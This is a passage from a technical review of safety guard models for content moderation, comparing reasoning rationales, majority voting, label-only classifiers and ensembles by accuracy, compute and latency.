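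Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model and not a guard, at its low and "xhigh" effort settings. They also tested it with the task split up, so that it judged one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy already assembled:

| Level | Rules per policy | Whole policy at once | Gain from xhigh over low effort | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: independent rules | 16.1 | 70.7 | small | 64.5 |
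| 1: exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 56.8 | +5.5 | 69.9 |
| 2: invented framework | 33.0 | 32.9 | +14.5 | 32.1 |

The scores for the whole policy come from the model's strongest setting. If that setting was xhigh, the model scored only about 18 on level 2 at low effort, so the extra reasoning nearly doubled its score. On independent rules (level 0), extra reasoning changed the score little, even though GPT-5.5 still had plenty of room to improve, getting the complete set exactly right in only 54% of cases.

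Zhang and colleagues traced many of the errors at this level to surface cues. The model reacts to a keyword and misses context, such as the chatbot quoting or denying a claim. A longer rationale could in principle correct such errors, but apparently it seldom does.

Level 2 policies are twice as long as level 0 policies, so part of the 14.5 points may come from having more rules to check rather than from the rules being unfamiliar. Splitting the task gives some idea of how much each matters. At level 1, splitting raises the score by 13.1 points, more than twice the gain from higher effort, which suggests that much of the difficulty at that level lies in finding and combining the right rules. At level 2, where the model still has to understand the invented framework, splitting doesn't help at all and the gain from higher effort is largest.

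Two features of the test could bias the comparison. Zhang and colleagues leave out cases that a model declines to judge (7.9% for GPT-5.5 in the main test), so the two effort levels may have been scored on different items. The labels come from votes among large language models, including GPT-5.4. Human experts agreed with these models on over 90% of a reviewed sample but, as with AdaGuard's hard pairs, longer reasoning might only bring a related model closer to the voting models' labels. Neither problem easily explains why the gain is so much larger on level 2 than on level 0.

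### Words or computation

Scores on the standard tests don't rise with the length of the reasoning, as they should if computation limited accuracy. NVIDIA's Llama guards trained on rationales score within 0.6 points of one another at zero, 15 and 300 tokens, and gpt-oss-safeguard gains nothing between 199 and 570. Guards with latent reasoning show the same pattern. Sai and colleagues matched GuardReasoner's average with six latent steps, and *RealGuard* reports cutting reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167 with no loss in its mean F1. Once a guard has had suitable training, neither the written reasoning nor the computation seems to add much accuracy on familiar rules.

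The rising curves, on CoSA and on the upper levels of SafePyramid, are harder to interpret because a longer rationale contains both more argument and more computation. In the LPG experiment on custom policies, ten latent steps added about four points, compared with five for written reasoning, which suggests that much of the gain comes from computation. The SafePyramid results suggest that how the computation is organised matters too. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judges one rule at a time, its score on level 1 rises from 12.1 to 64.7. Splitting the task takes more computation in total, but it also gives the model a plan that it evidently didn't produce in its own reasoning. Researchers could separate the effects of argument and computation on CoSA by training NVIDIA's one-sentence guard with about 285 filler tokens after the sentence.

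More training data can also make up for shorter reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues added 1,080 dialogues in which the guard must judge whether a user stays on the topics an instruction allows. This data raised the one-sentence guard's average on custom policies from 85.4 to 87.6, almost equal to the 87.8 of the full-length guard trained without it. It also raised the full-length guard's average to 89.3, so the longer rationale still had a 1.7-point advantage when both guards trained on the same data.

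## Majority voting over several samples

A guard can write several separate rationales for the same input, instead of one longer one, and give the most common verdict. For the tiger exchange, it might label the response harmful in four of five rationales because robbing a zoo is a crime, and harmless in the fifth because it treats the advice as a joke. Its final verdict would then be "harmful", by majority vote.

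### What the vote estimates

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method under its usual name, self-consistency. If sample $i$ ends in the verdict $y_i$, the vote over $N$ samples is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the verdict $y$ and 0 otherwise. As $N$ grows, the share of samples with verdict $y$ approaches

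$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r P_\theta(r \mid x)\,P_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

This is the guard's overall probability of the verdict, which the usual score approximates from a single rationale. Voting estimates it from several.

A label-only guard doesn't need such an estimate, because one forward pass gives $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ directly. That pass already identifies the more probable label, which majority voting over random samples only slowly approaches. Suppose the guard assigns "harmful" a probability of 0.7. If it always outputs the more probable label, it returns "harmful" every time. If it samples its label at random, it returns "harmful" 70% of the time with one sample, 78.4% with a majority of three and about 95% with a majority of fifteen.

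Comparing a reasoning guard scored by voting with a label-only guard scored once is therefore uneven, because the reasoning guard uses several times the computation on top of the tokens in each rationale. The label-only guard can't use the same budget by voting over its own samples, so it would need another method, such as a larger model or several separately trained guards.

Scoring a reasoning guard on one sampled rationale adds randomness that a label-only guard doesn't have. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, removes this randomness. But it follows only one rationale, and most of the guard's other rationales might lead to a different verdict.

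### When voting helps and when it hurts

Let $p$ be the probability that a guard judges a given item correctly with one newly sampled rationale. A vote of three is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p).$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the gain over a single sample, $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. The gain is zero for items that the guard always or never gets right. For other items, it is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when $p$ is below. The gain is largest at $p \approx 0.79$, where three votes improve the chance of a correct verdict by only 9.6 percentage points.

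Consider an invented test set in which the guard always judges 85% of items correctly, gets another 10% right with probability 0.7, and gets the last 5% right with probability 0.2. Each cell gives the contribution to overall accuracy, in percentage points:

| Items | One sample | Three votes | Seven votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with $p = 1$ | 85.00 | 85.00 | 85.00 | 85.00 |
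| 10% with $p = 0.7$ | 7.00 | 7.84 | 8.74 | 10.00 |
| 5% with $p = 0.2$ | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 93.00 | 93.36 | 93.91 | 95.00 |

Accuracy is 93.0% with one sample, 93.4% with three and approaches 95.0% with many. Seven votes deliver less than half of the eventual gain.

Voting can't correct the last 5% because the guard's errors on these items are systematic. For example, four rationales out of five might treat the word "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process as a sign that the user wants to hurt someone. Sampling more rationales makes this error more likely. The guard has a 20% chance of being right with one rationale, 10.4% with a majority vote over three, and close to zero with a vote over many.

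*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is too optimistic in stating that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples and approaches 100% if the model is right more often than not. This holds for a single item with $p$ above one half, but not for a whole test set. The guard in the example is right 93% of the time on average, yet voting can't raise its accuracy above 95%.

According to the guide, voting can also succeed when a model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers differ. This helps in mathematics, where a wrong calculation can produce any number. In the guide's example, voting over 40 samples raises the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. A guard choosing between "harmful" and "harmless" cannot benefit in this way, because all its wrong verdicts on an item are the same.

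### How much a guard's verdicts vary

The potential gain from majority voting depends on how many items get different verdicts from different rationales. Sreedhar and colleagues had a reasoning guard judge the WildGuardMix training set four times, and it classified 85% of the items correctly all four times. They treat an item as close to the guard's decision boundary if the guard got it right two or three times.

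The 85% isn't necessarily the share of items with $p = 1$. An item with $p = 0.9$ also comes out right four times in a row about 66% of the time, and the invented guard above would pass the same check on 87.4% of items. The real guard may also have been trained on these examples, which would make its verdicts more stable on them than on new ones. Sreedhar and colleagues don't say how many of the other 15% the guard gets wrong every time, and voting can't correct those.

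After a second round of fine-tuning with extra copies of the boundary items, the average F1 on standard tests rose from 84.1 to 84.8. The test scores are averaged over four generations, so they estimate the accuracy of a single sample, but any three of those outputs would be enough to calculate a voted score.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* samples five rationales per input from the 3B version of GuardReasoner-VL and compares their verdicts in pairs. The paired verdicts differ on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of items with images. On the other 97.5% of text items, the first two votes agree, so a third can't change the outcome.

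This disagreement rate also limits how much voting can improve accuracy. On an item with probability $p$, two rationales disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is above one half, unlimited voting raises accuracy on the item by $1-p$, which is never more than $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. The average gain over a test set therefore can't exceed the disagreement rate. A similar calculation shows that the gain from three votes is at most half the disagreement rate.

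Voting can therefore raise this guard's accuracy on text by at most 2.5 points with unlimited votes and 1.25 points with three. For images, the limits are 7.8 and 3.9 points. Actual gains are likely to be well below these limits. In the invented example, unlimited voting gains only 2.0 points, although the disagreement rate is 5.8%. Disagreement rates also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, so a higher temperature would produce more disagreement.

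### Voting experiments on other tasks

No published work appears to plot accuracy against the number of sampled rationales on ToxicChat, WildGuardTest or the other standard moderation tests. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports that majority voting changed 5.08% of verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

*Case as Judge* (2026) plots a voting curve for content moderation, but the votes come from similar past cases retrieved from a library. Going from 4 to 16 cases raises precision on unsafe content from 72% to 85% and recall from 73% to 82%, with little change beyond that. Each retrieved case can add new information. Another rationale from the same guard is generated from the same input and weights, so there is no reason to expect as steep a curve from voting over rationales.

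The closest test with sampled reasoning comes from Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*. They study decentralised autonomous organisations, groups whose members vote on a written proposal that software then executes on a blockchain. A dishonest member can describe a harmless change and attach code that takes the group's money. The guard asks GPT-4o to find a passage in the description that supports each action in the code. Cai and colleagues tested it on 144 proposals with different numbers of passes. The last two columns below are the counts implied by their precision and recall:

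| Passes | F1 | Mismatched proposals caught (of 88) | Matching proposals flagged (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 82 | 32 |
| 3 | 84.3 | 86 | 30 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 86 | 31 |
| 7 | 83.5 | 86 | 32 |

F1 rises by about three points with three passes and then levels off. The gain comes from six verdicts: four more mismatches caught and two fewer false alarms. The false alarms return at seven passes. Cai and colleagues argue that the improvement isn't luck because every run with several passes recovered the same two borderline proposals, but their recall figures imply four recovered proposals.

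It's also unclear how they took the votes. The text describes separate parallel passes, but the printed prompt instructs the model to reason five times within one reply and report the most frequent result. Passes within one reply aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in context. If every pass in the experiment used that prompt, even the single-pass score includes an informal vote.

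Another result in the same paper suggests that part of a gain from voting may come only from reducing the noise that random sampling adds. With a simpler prompt and no voting, GPT-4o's F1 was 79.1 at a temperature of 1 and 83.4 at a temperature of 0, where the model picks the most probable token each time. That 4.3-point difference is larger than the paper's gain from voting. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 79.6 at both temperatures, so the effect isn't general, but a voting experiment should still include a run at temperature 0.

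*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on multiple-choice questions about law and safety, such as consumer rights and domestic violence. It sampled five answers per question from each of 20 general models, and voting raised average accuracy for 18 of them. Models that already gave consistent answers, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed. Vicuna 13B, the weakest model at about 30% accuracy, lost 0.6 points.

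Cao and colleagues raised each model's temperature slightly for this test and measured the gain against single answers at that higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 70B, voting raised accuracy by 2.4 points to 76.6%. The same model scored 75.2% with one answer at its normal temperature, so the gain over ordinary use is 1.4 points.

The figures for GPT-4o are also slightly inconsistent. It answered 82.8% of the questions correctly at least three times out of five, so its majority-vote accuracy should be at least 82.8%, but the reported figure is 81.2%. Unless the two figures come from different samples, one of them is wrong, and gains of about a point in this study are uncertain.

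*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared a vote over five samples with greedy decoding on maths problems. It tested two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each in a full and a compressed version, on two sets of 200 problems. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other.

These net changes include many individual losses. Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, depending on the setting. In the setting with the net loss, it corrected 8 wrong answers and made 14 correct ones wrong. With only 22 changed answers, a difference of 6 could easily be chance, so the study is better evidence that voting makes some correct answers wrong than that it lowers overall accuracy.

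Yang and colleagues limit their claims to mathematics, and the main cause they identify for voting doing harm can't occur in a guard with two labels. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes because the rest were scattered across other answers. With two possible verdicts, the winner always has at least three of five votes, so a guard's vote goes wrong only when most of the sampled rationales lead to the wrong verdict.

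In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on models that were usually wrong, using 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 65.7% of the questions. Most items in standard moderation tests are much easier for a guard than these questions were for the two models, so voting should hurt far fewer of them. Results on a test set of ambiguous requests or unfamiliar policies could be closer to Bahuguna's.

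### Vote share as a score

The votes can also provide a score for setting thresholds. If $k$ of $N$ rationales lead to "harmful", the vote share is $k/N$, and an operator can require more or less than a simple majority before flagging an item. Suppose that 70% of a guard's rationales for a harmful item end in "harmful", and 20% of those for a harmless item do. With three samples, the guard flags the two items with these probabilities:

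| Votes required | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97.3% | 48.8% |
| At least two | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.8% |

Vote share can show uncertainty that the usual single-rationale score hides, because a model can be nearly certain after each rationale even when different rationales lead to different answers. For GuardReasoner-VL, the single-rationale score is 0 or 1 on 99.8% of items. Bahuguna found similar certainty in Qwen's samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. In at least half of these samples, the model gave its chosen letter more than 700 million times the probability of the best alternative.

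If 99% of the possible rationales for one item support "harmful" and 60% do for another, all five votes will be "harmful" about 95% of the time for the first item and 8% of the time for the second.

But vote share is a coarse score. Five samples give only six possible values, and the strictest rule flags an item only when every sample labels it harmful. If a guard labels 25 of 1,000 harmless items harmful in every rationale, even that rule has a false-positive rate of at least 2.5%. The only way to get the rate down to 1% is then to flag nothing, so recall at 1% false positives is zero however many samples the guard takes.

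Most items will probably get a unanimous vote. Five samples split with probability $5p(1-p)\,[1-p(1-p)]$, which is at most 2.5 times the rate at which two samples disagree. GuardReasoner-VL's two-sample disagreement rate on text is 2.5%, so at least 93.75% of items would have a vote share of exactly 0 or 1. The operator would need another score to rank the items within each of these two groups. This could be the guard's direct score with reasoning off, which Chegini and colleagues use in a similar way when they average the scores from the two modes.

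Unanimous votes can also be wrong. Among the questions on which Bahuguna's samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. A guard's unanimous verdicts on ordinary moderation items should be far more reliable, but the errors that remain after voting are also the most likely to have a high vote share. Nobody seems to have published a guard's recall at 1% false positives with vote share as the score.

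## Comparisons at equal inference cost

An operator with enough compute to generate a written rationale, or to take a vote over several, could instead use that compute to run a larger label-only guard. Comparing the two options at equal compute requires first estimating how much each one uses.

### Counting the arithmetic

A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a language model is

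$$C \approx 2 \times N \times T,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens processed, input and output together. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The formula ignores the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add little for texts of a few hundred tokens.

An 8B guard given a 300-token input writes about 260 tokens if it reasons, counting both the rationale and the verdict, and 17 if it gives only its labels. Reasoning brings the total to $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 560$ operations, or about 9.0 trillion, compared with about 5.1 trillion for labels alone. The output is 15 times as long, but the computation rises by only 77% because the guard has to process the input in both cases.

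The label-only guard that matches the reasoning guard's arithmetic has

$$8\text{B} \times \frac{300 + 260}{300 + 17} \approx 14\text{B}$$

parameters. Five sampled rationales can share one pass over the input, so they take $300 + 5 \times 260 = 1{,}600$ tokens and cost about as much as a label-only guard of 40B. Software that processes the input again for every sample would raise that to 71B.

These equivalents depend heavily on the length of the input:

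| Input tokens | Label-only size matching one 8B rationale | Label-only size matching five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37B | 161B |
| 300 | 14B | 40B |
| 2,000 | 9B | 13B |

Writing a rationale for a short user prompt takes as much computation as running a very large classifier on it. For a long conversation, or an input that contains a long custom policy, the rationale adds little to the total. Written rationales have shown their clearest gains on custom policies, so they may add relatively little computation where they help most.

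### Why delay grows faster than arithmetic

A guard can process all 300 input tokens in one pass, but it has to generate its output one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. On every pass, the processor must fetch all of the model's weights from memory. When the guard handles a single request, this fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic.

The weights of an 8B model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, reads from its memory at roughly 3.3 terabytes per second, so each pass takes at least 5 milliseconds. At that rate, 17 tokens take 0.08 seconds and 260 tokens take 1.3 seconds. The 14B label-only guard would need about 0.14 seconds for its labels, which makes it about nine times as fast as the 8B reasoning guard for the same amount of arithmetic. A label-only guard with the same delay as the reasoning guard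 could have around 120B parameters, although it would need several processors to hold them.

Timings from Sai and colleagues fit this account and suggest that delay depends mostly on the number of passes through the model. They measured about 15 milliseconds per output token for GuardReasoner 8B and about 18 milliseconds per latent step for CoLaGuard, even though CoLaGuard produces no text during those steps. On a 300-token input, going from zero to six latent steps adds roughly 2% more arithmetic but raises the delay by 45%, from 236 to 342 milliseconds.

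A busy server can use less hardware time per request by processing requests in batches. It fetches the weights once per pass for the whole batch, so the hardware time per check gets closer to the time the arithmetic alone takes. Each user still has to wait for all the passes in their own request.

### One guard, three running times

Three papers timed GuardReasoner 8B and got results that differ by a factor of 123:

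| Source | GuardReasoner 8B, ms per query | Label-only 8B guard in the same setup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 35.77 | 13.87 | 2.6 |
| *RealGuard* | 792 | 67.7 | 11.7 |
| Sai and colleagues | 4,408 | 110.6 (Llama Guard 3) | 39.9 |

The outputs are similar in length, at 260 to 289 tokens. The main difference is how many requests the processor handles at once. Liu and colleagues used one H100 with vLLM, a program that batches requests. Their figure works out to 0.14 milliseconds per token, about 35 times faster than one H100 could fetch the weights for a single request. They must have run many requests together and divided the total time by the number of queries. The 35.77 milliseconds is therefore processor time per check, and a user would have waited much longer.

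*RealGuard* used batches of eight. Sai and colleagues don't give a batch size, but 15 milliseconds per token is plausible for ordinary software handling one request at a time. The ratios in the last column vary with batching. With heavy batching, the rationale multiplies the inference cost by 2.6, not far above the 1.8 expected from the arithmetic. With little or no batching, the ratio moves towards the ratio of output tokens.

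An operator's costs therefore depend more on the serving software than on the choice of guard. At Liu and colleagues' rate, a million checks on one H100 take about 10 hours with GuardReasoner 8B and about 4 hours with the label-only guard. At Sai and colleagues' rate, they would take 1,224 hours with GuardReasoner.

The ratios also depend on how many tokens the label-only guard writes. Llama Guard 3 writes about three tokens and takes 29 milliseconds in *RealGuard*'s setup. The paper's own label-only guard has the same Llama 3.1 8B base but writes three labels in 15 tokens and takes 68 milliseconds. Part of the 39.9 ratio in the last row comes from Llama Guard's short format and would disappear if the classifier had to write longer labels.

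Sreedhar and colleagues measured how much time rationales add to their own guards' checks, using vLLM on eight Nvidia A100 processors. A check takes 0.019 seconds without a rationale, 171% longer with a full rationale, and 35% longer with a one-sentence rationale. The 171% increase, which means 2.7 times the original time, agrees well with Liu and colleagues' ratio. The 35% increase is high for a sentence of about 15 tokens, which would add only 5% to the arithmetic in the worked example. The one-sentence guard matched the full-length one on standard tests, so the shorter rationale is the better choice there, but a guard with reasoning off avoids the 35% overhead too.

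Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in June 2026, compares many guards on the same hardware. The testing firm produced it with NVIDIA, which has several guards in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently. The report plots average F1 on WildGuardTest's prompts, ToxicChat and XSTest against latency. Two of the guards, NVIDIA's 4B reasoning guard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, are included with reasoning both on and off.

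Artificial Analysis timed the models by sending 450 prompts one at a time. This is a sensible way to measure how long a user waits, but it is also the setup in which a rationale appears to add the most delay. The prompts have no chatbot response attached, so the input is short and the rationale makes up more of the work. A company that screens millions of stored conversations overnight would care about processor time instead, and could reach a different ranking.

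How much delay matters also depends on whether the guard is checking the prompt or the response. As Artificial Analysis points out, an application can often check a user's prompt while the chatbot is working on its reply. The application may have to hold back the response until the guard has finished checking it.

### LeanGuard and the hundredfold saving

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* claims that its label-only encoder, LeanGuard, needs about 100 times less inference compute than a reasoning guard. The claim rests on a formula. If the reasoning guard has $|\theta|$ parameters and writes $T$ tokens, and the encoder has $|\phi|$ parameters, the paper puts the ratio of their costs at

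$$(T + 1) \cdot \frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|}$$

or more. GuardReasoner 1B has 1.24 billion parameters and LeanGuard 395 million, so the second factor is 3.1. The first factor counts a complete pass over the input for every token the guard writes.

Guards don't normally run that way. The software keeps the intermediate results for every token it has already processed, in what is called a key-value cache, so a new token costs one token's worth of arithmetic. With a 300-token input and the 254 tokens that GuardReasoner 1B writes on average, the ratio becomes

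$$\frac{300 + 254}{300} \times 3.1 \approx 6.$$

The paper's formula would give about 800 for the same case. LeanGuard's saving in arithmetic is therefore closer to sixfold than a hundredfold.

The claim of a hundredfold difference is more reasonable for delay. LeanGuard needs one pass, while GuardReasoner 1B needs about 254 passes through a model three times the size, so the figure is plausible when requests arrive one at a time. But the paper also applies it to serving costs, where it seems unachievable. GuardReasoner 1B takes 26.55 milliseconds of processor time per check in Liu and colleagues' batched setup. LeanGuard would have to run at about 90% of an H100's theoretical peak speed to do a 300-token check in a hundredth of that time.

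Even a sixfold saving is attractive if accuracy doesn't suffer. LeanGuard averages 82.90, above GuardReasoner 1B's 82.05 and GuardReasoner 3B's 82.50. The lead over the 3B guard is uncertain because its score comes from Liu and colleagues, whose program scored the 1B guard 0.3 points lower than the paper's own program did. Adding 0.3 points to the 3B guard's score would leave LeanGuard only 0.1 points ahead.

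The comparison shows that an operator can get the same average score with less computation. It can't show whether the rationale helps a 1B model, because the encoder has newer pretraining. GuardReasoner 8B scores 1.2 points higher than LeanGuard but uses about 38 times as much arithmetic.

LeanGuard has limits that these averages don't capture. It has three fixed outputs and can't take a policy as input, so an operator who changes the rules must retrain it. It also reads only a limited amount of text. In the paper's tests, 512 tokens were enough to match GuardReasoner 1B, because most public test items are short or have the decisive content near the beginning. In a real application, a user could put a harmful request after the cut-off.

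### A larger label-only guard

The most direct rival to an 8B reasoning guard would be a 14B label-only guard trained on the same data. *RealGuard* doesn't include one, but its label-only and written-rationale controls come in three sizes, which allows a rough comparison. The arithmetic below assumes a 300-token input, and the times for guards with rationales are those of the released GuardReasoner models:

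| Guard | Operations, trillions | Time, ms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, label-only | 0.8 | 29 | 81.50 |
| 1B, with rationales | 1.4 | 425 | 82.04 |
| 3B, label-only | 2.0 | 50 | 82.98 |
| 3B, with rationales | 3.7 | 622 | 82.78 |
| 8B, label-only | 5.1 | 68 | 82.95 |
| 8B, with rationales | 9.4 | 792 | 83.61 |

The 3B label-only guard needs about 40% more arithmetic than the 1B guard with rationales, but it scores 0.94 points higher and answers in about an eighth of the time. The 8B label-only guard needs 35% more arithmetic than the 3B guard with rationales, but it scores 0.17 points higher and answers in about a ninth of the time. If we interpolate between sizes to make the arithmetic exactly equal, the label-only guards lead by roughly 0.4 and 0.2 points. Each score comes from one training run, so the two kinds of guard are close to tied at equal arithmetic, though the label-only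 guards are clearly faster.

At the largest model size, the comparison could favor rationales. The 8B guard with rationales has the best score in the table, and a label-only guard using the same inference compute would have about 15B parameters. Label-only accuracy doesn't rise between 3B and 8B, so there is little reason to expect a 15B version to gain the 0.66 points needed to match it. Once increasing model size stops helping, a rationale may be the better use of extra compute, although the 8B guard with latent steps scored even higher.

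Qwen3Guard, a family of label-only guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, also stops improving with size. Operators can count its middle label, "controversial", as either harmless or harmful. In *RealGuard*'s tests, the 4B version averages 84.52 F1 when the label counts as harmless and 82.91 when it counts as harmful, and the 8B version averages 84.50 and 82.82. GuardReasoner 8B averages 83.95, about half a point below both versions in the first case and a point above them in the second, and takes more than 12 times as long as either. The guards differ in base model and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but an operator choosing between them would have trouble justifying the extra delay for a gain of, at best, about one point.

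Liu and colleagues' timings suggest that extra parameters can add less time than extra tokens, even on a well-batched server. Their 8B label-only guard takes 13.87 milliseconds per query and GuardReasoner 1B takes 26.55, although the arithmetic formula assigns almost four times as much computation to the 8B guard. Going from 1B to 8B raises the label-only guard's time by 65%, while adding rationales triples the 1B guard's time.

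All of these scores come from standard tests, where rationales help least. On CoSA, Sreedhar and colleagues' 8B Llama guards scored 3 to 6 points higher when they wrote full rationales. A fair comparison would use a label-only guard somewhat larger than 8B, but Sreedhar and colleagues did not train one. Matching gains of that size with extra parameters would be harder than matching the smaller gains on standard tests.

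### Size against reasoning on general tasks

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a larger controlled experiment on this trade-off in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, though not with guard models. They had a teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same 1.6 million questions twice, once with reasoning and once directly. They then trained student models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 14B, on one set of answers or the other. The students therefore differ only in size and in whether they learned to reason.

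On mathematics and open-ended general questions, 3B models that reason come close to or match 14B models that don't. On general multiple-choice questions the gains are small and inconsistent, and below 1.5B parameters the models without reasoning remain competitive. A guard chooses between a few fixed labels, which looks more like answering multiple-choice questions than like the other tasks. The small gains on multiple choice therefore fit the small differences between guards on standard tests.

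A 3B model that matches a 14B model by reasoning doesn't necessarily use less compute. Suppose a question has 300 tokens and the 14B model's direct answer has another 300. By the arithmetic formula, the 3B model uses less compute only if its reasoning and answer together are less than about eight times as long as the direct answer. Boizard and colleagues put the usual range at 5 to 20 times as long in *Scale or Reason?*, a revised version of the study, so the 3B model could use either less compute or more.

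The revised version covers 18 test sets and compares models at matched compute. In most settings, models without reasoning are on or near the frontier, meaning few or no alternatives are more accurate for the same compute. Models with reasoning reach the frontier only on open-ended tasks and only with at least 7B parameters. Even there, training on a mix with 25% to 50% reasoning examples gives most of the accuracy gain with much less compute. GuardReasoner's rationales are about 15 times as long as its labels, which is within the range that Boizard and colleagues describe. However, its inputs are long compared with its labels, so reasoning adds relatively less compute for a guard than for a chatbot that writes long answers anyway.

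### Ensembles and selective reasoning

Running five separately trained label-only guards would take about as much compute as sampling five rationales from one guard. Each of the five has to process the input itself, so together they handle $5 \times 317 = 1{,}585$ tokens, almost the same as the voting guard's 1,600. The five can run in parallel, which keeps the delay close to that of a single classifier, but their weights take up five times as much memory.

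An ensemble could correct errors that voting over rationales cannot, because its members have different weights. If five guards are each right on 88% of items, a majority of them is right on 98.6% if their errors are independent, but only 88% if they all make the same errors. Guards that share a base model and training set probably make much the same errors, so an operator should vary the base model or the data. Averaging the guards' scores would also give a finer scale for setting a strict threshold than counting five votes.

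A cheaper option is to give every item a direct verdict and write a rationale only for the doubtful ones, as AdaGuard learned to do for a minority of policies. If a fraction $h$ of items gets a rationale, the average number of tokens per item in the worked example is

$$317 + 260h.$$

With $h = 0.1$, this is 343, only 8% above the label-only guard. With *RealGuard*'s timings for the two 8B guards, the average delay would be about 147 milliseconds, but one item in ten would take around 860 milliseconds.

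The 8% figure assumes that the guard can reuse its cached input for the second pass, which depends on the position of the marker that switches reasoning on. Sreedhar and colleagues put the marker at the start of the prompt. Changing it there changes everything computed after it, so the guard would have to process the input again and the overhead would be 18%. The released NVIDIA guard that Artificial Analysis tested has its marker at the end, so it can reuse the cached conversation.

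Selective reasoning can improve only the items it selects. The simplest rule is to select items whose direct score is close to 0.5, but this would miss cases in which the guard is confident and wrong. Finding those cases requires a second check of items that look easy, which a small encoder could do with a few percent of the larger guard's computation.
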